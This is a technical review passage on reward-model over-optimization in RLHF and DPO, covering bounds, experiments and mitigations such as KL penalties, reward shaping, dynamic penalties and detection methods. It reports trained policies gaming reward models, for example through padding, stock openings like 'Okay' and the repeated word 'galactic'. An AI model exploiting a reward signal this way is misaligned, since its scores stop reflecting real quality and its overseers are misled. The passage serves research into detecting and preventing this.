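The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can select for quality only so strongly, which caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of the suitable responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws improves only with the square root of $\log n$.

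Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference model can't raise the bound and risks over-optimization. New data raise the bound slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse, so the experiment rules those out, but it barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic rules. It also used best-of-$N$ and reweighted samples instead of trained policies, so developers can't yet use the results to set a KL limit for online DPO.

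### The same curve in DPO

Offline DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops increasing the implicit margin once it reaches a fixed value. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss.

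Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With weak KL control, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

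Rafailov and colleagues explain that these losses constrain only relative probabilities, so probability can shift to responses that appear in none of the preference pairs. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on validation pairs had no visible relation to the win rate. Adding a length penalty changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so length can't have been the only cause.

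### A learned copy of the judge

NVIDIA's controlled study, in which the scorer was also the true judge, left out this whole problem. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their online runs with a reward model trained on the judge's preference labels, which is closer to the position of a developer who has only human comparisons. These are the true judge's win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, which came from outside the training collection:

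| Training | Source of the reward signal | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | True judge's labels | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Online backward KL | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online RLOO | True judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Online backward KL | Learned copy | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Online RLOO | Learned copy | 56.7% | 53.8% |

When trained against the learned copy of the judge, the 70B policy barely improved on its starting point. Its score from the copy kept rising during training while its score from the true judge fell. Changing the loss made little difference. Offline DPO, which learned directly from the preference labels, did far better than either online method did with the copy.

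Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared offline DPO with three-round DPO, as a reward model fitted to the same labels helped. Their policy generated new responses only three times, which may have left less room for exploitation, but the models, data and losses also differed. Sun and colleagues also didn't look for the best way to train their reward model, so their result shows how badly online training can go with an ordinary reward model, but not that it always goes badly. They recommend online training when a strong reward model or an answer-checking program is available, and offline rounds with new comparisons each time for teams with enough human labellers.

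### Stronger KL control and early stopping

The easiest remedies are to raise the penalty coefficient $\beta$ or to stop training sooner. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect in their experiments, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made it stop moving earlier. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

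Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but raised the policy's win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. Neither method fixes the reward model itself, and choosing the right penalty or stopping point requires another measure of quality.

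### Shaping the reward

Fu and colleagues also propose a smoother limit. They subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through the logistic function:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The result is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating the reference response. It changes fastest when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and it cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation also flattens high scores, but it has no lower limit.

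After one pass through the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model:

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized score | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Merged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 | 67.0% |
| Logistic function | 70.8% |

The collapse with raw scores is so complete that exploitation may not fully explain it. Large rewards also make PPO's value model hard to train, and Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no value model. Like the log-sigmoid, the logistic function would change nothing in hard-label DPO. But in their PPO runs it made early stopping easier, because the win rate stayed high for longer and the training reward levelled off at about the right time to stop.

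### Reweighting old labels

Instead of restraining the policy, Ackermann and colleagues adapt the reward model to it without collecting new labels:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting policy $\pi_1$.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy $\pi_t$ has become more likely to write.
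4. Make the current policy the new reference model and continue training.

The weight in the third step is

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}$$

On average, the weighted loss over the old pairs equals the loss over pairs from the current policy. This is *importance weighting*, a standard correction in statistics. It requires the probability of each response under the policy that generated it, which rules out many public datasets.

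With a reward model as the true judge, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the method wrote better summaries than the references in 73.6% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for PPO with the same number of samples. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 79.8% with the method and 64.9% with GRPO. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. A few pairs can have weights large enough to dominate the loss, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments. This turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. In a test with a single random seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference model forward without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO also helped,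 but less than the full method. Importance weighting also can't provide judgements on new kinds of response, because all the labels are still for the old ones.

### Penalties that change during training

In October 2026 Baldo and colleagues published Dynalize, a method that searches for exploits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looking for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. If it finds such a pattern in responses to at least two prompts, it can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. The method removes a penalty once sampled responses no longer trigger it.

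They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, using a GRPO-style method. Outside benchmarks measured the results:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

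Without penalties, the reward model's score kept climbing and ended higher than with penalties, while the benchmark results declined. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided the decline, but the penalties also raised the peak. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. With Kimi K3 as the judge instead, the final gap was similar, at 4.06 to 3.54.

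Dynalize can act only after a pattern has appeared in several responses, and the judge adds computing time at every step. Each run covered a single task, and exploits might be harder to spot with mixed prompts.

### Retraining on new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on their choices. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients every time, the total gain is

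$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds thus adds $b\,d\log k$, which is $0.69\,b\,d$ for two rounds and $1.39\,b\,d$ for four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula must fail for very short rounds, and the assumption that the coefficients are constant was not tested.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small Pythia policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, used in place of human annotators, labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions of the procedure gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample.

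The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Dong and colleagues, however, had continued from round to round with no loss of quality. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty and thousands of PPO steps per round, so their policies probably had more over-optimization to recover from.

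Adding labels that target known exploits may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected response contained a pattern that Dynalize had found in counselling. They added these to the 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. The new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different patterns. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so the test revealed neither set of weaknesses. However, they tried only one round, with pairs built by a program. None of these studies measured how well repeated rounds of human comparisons work.

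### Detecting the problem

A policy's score from the reward model it was trained on is a poor measure of progress, because the score can rise when responses improve, when the reward model overrates them more, or both. Training favors responses that the reward model overrates, so this error tends to grow. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the same reward model does the scoring, since it also overrates habits such as padding on those prompts.

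Developers can instead score each checkpoint with both the reward model and a second scorer that isn't used in training, then plot the two scores. If the reward model's score rises while the other falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. The second scorer should have a different base model and different preference data, like Eisenstein and colleagues' prompted judge, because a scorer similar to the reward model is likely to share its errors.

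A calibration check also uses the size of the margin. Fu and colleagues found that before exploitation began, the preference probabilities implied by the reward model closely matched the policy's measured win rates. An average margin of 3 over the reference responses implies a win rate of about 95%. If an independent judge prefers the policy's responses only 60% of the time, the scores no longer track quality.

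Human comparisons are still necessary because the second scorer can also be wrong. Raters can compare responses from the current and an earlier checkpoint without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, enough to catch a clear decline but not a slight one. Raters can also be fooled. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which RLHF made incorrect responses more convincing, so factual answers need checking against sources.

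Some exploits show up only across many responses. One counselling reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but in Baldo and colleagues' run without penalties, the share of such replies grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Counting lengths, lists, opening words and repeated phrases on a fixed set of prompts takes little work and can reveal such changes early. The policy's written reasoning is also worth tracking, even though the reward model doesn't score it. In the creative-writing run, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.
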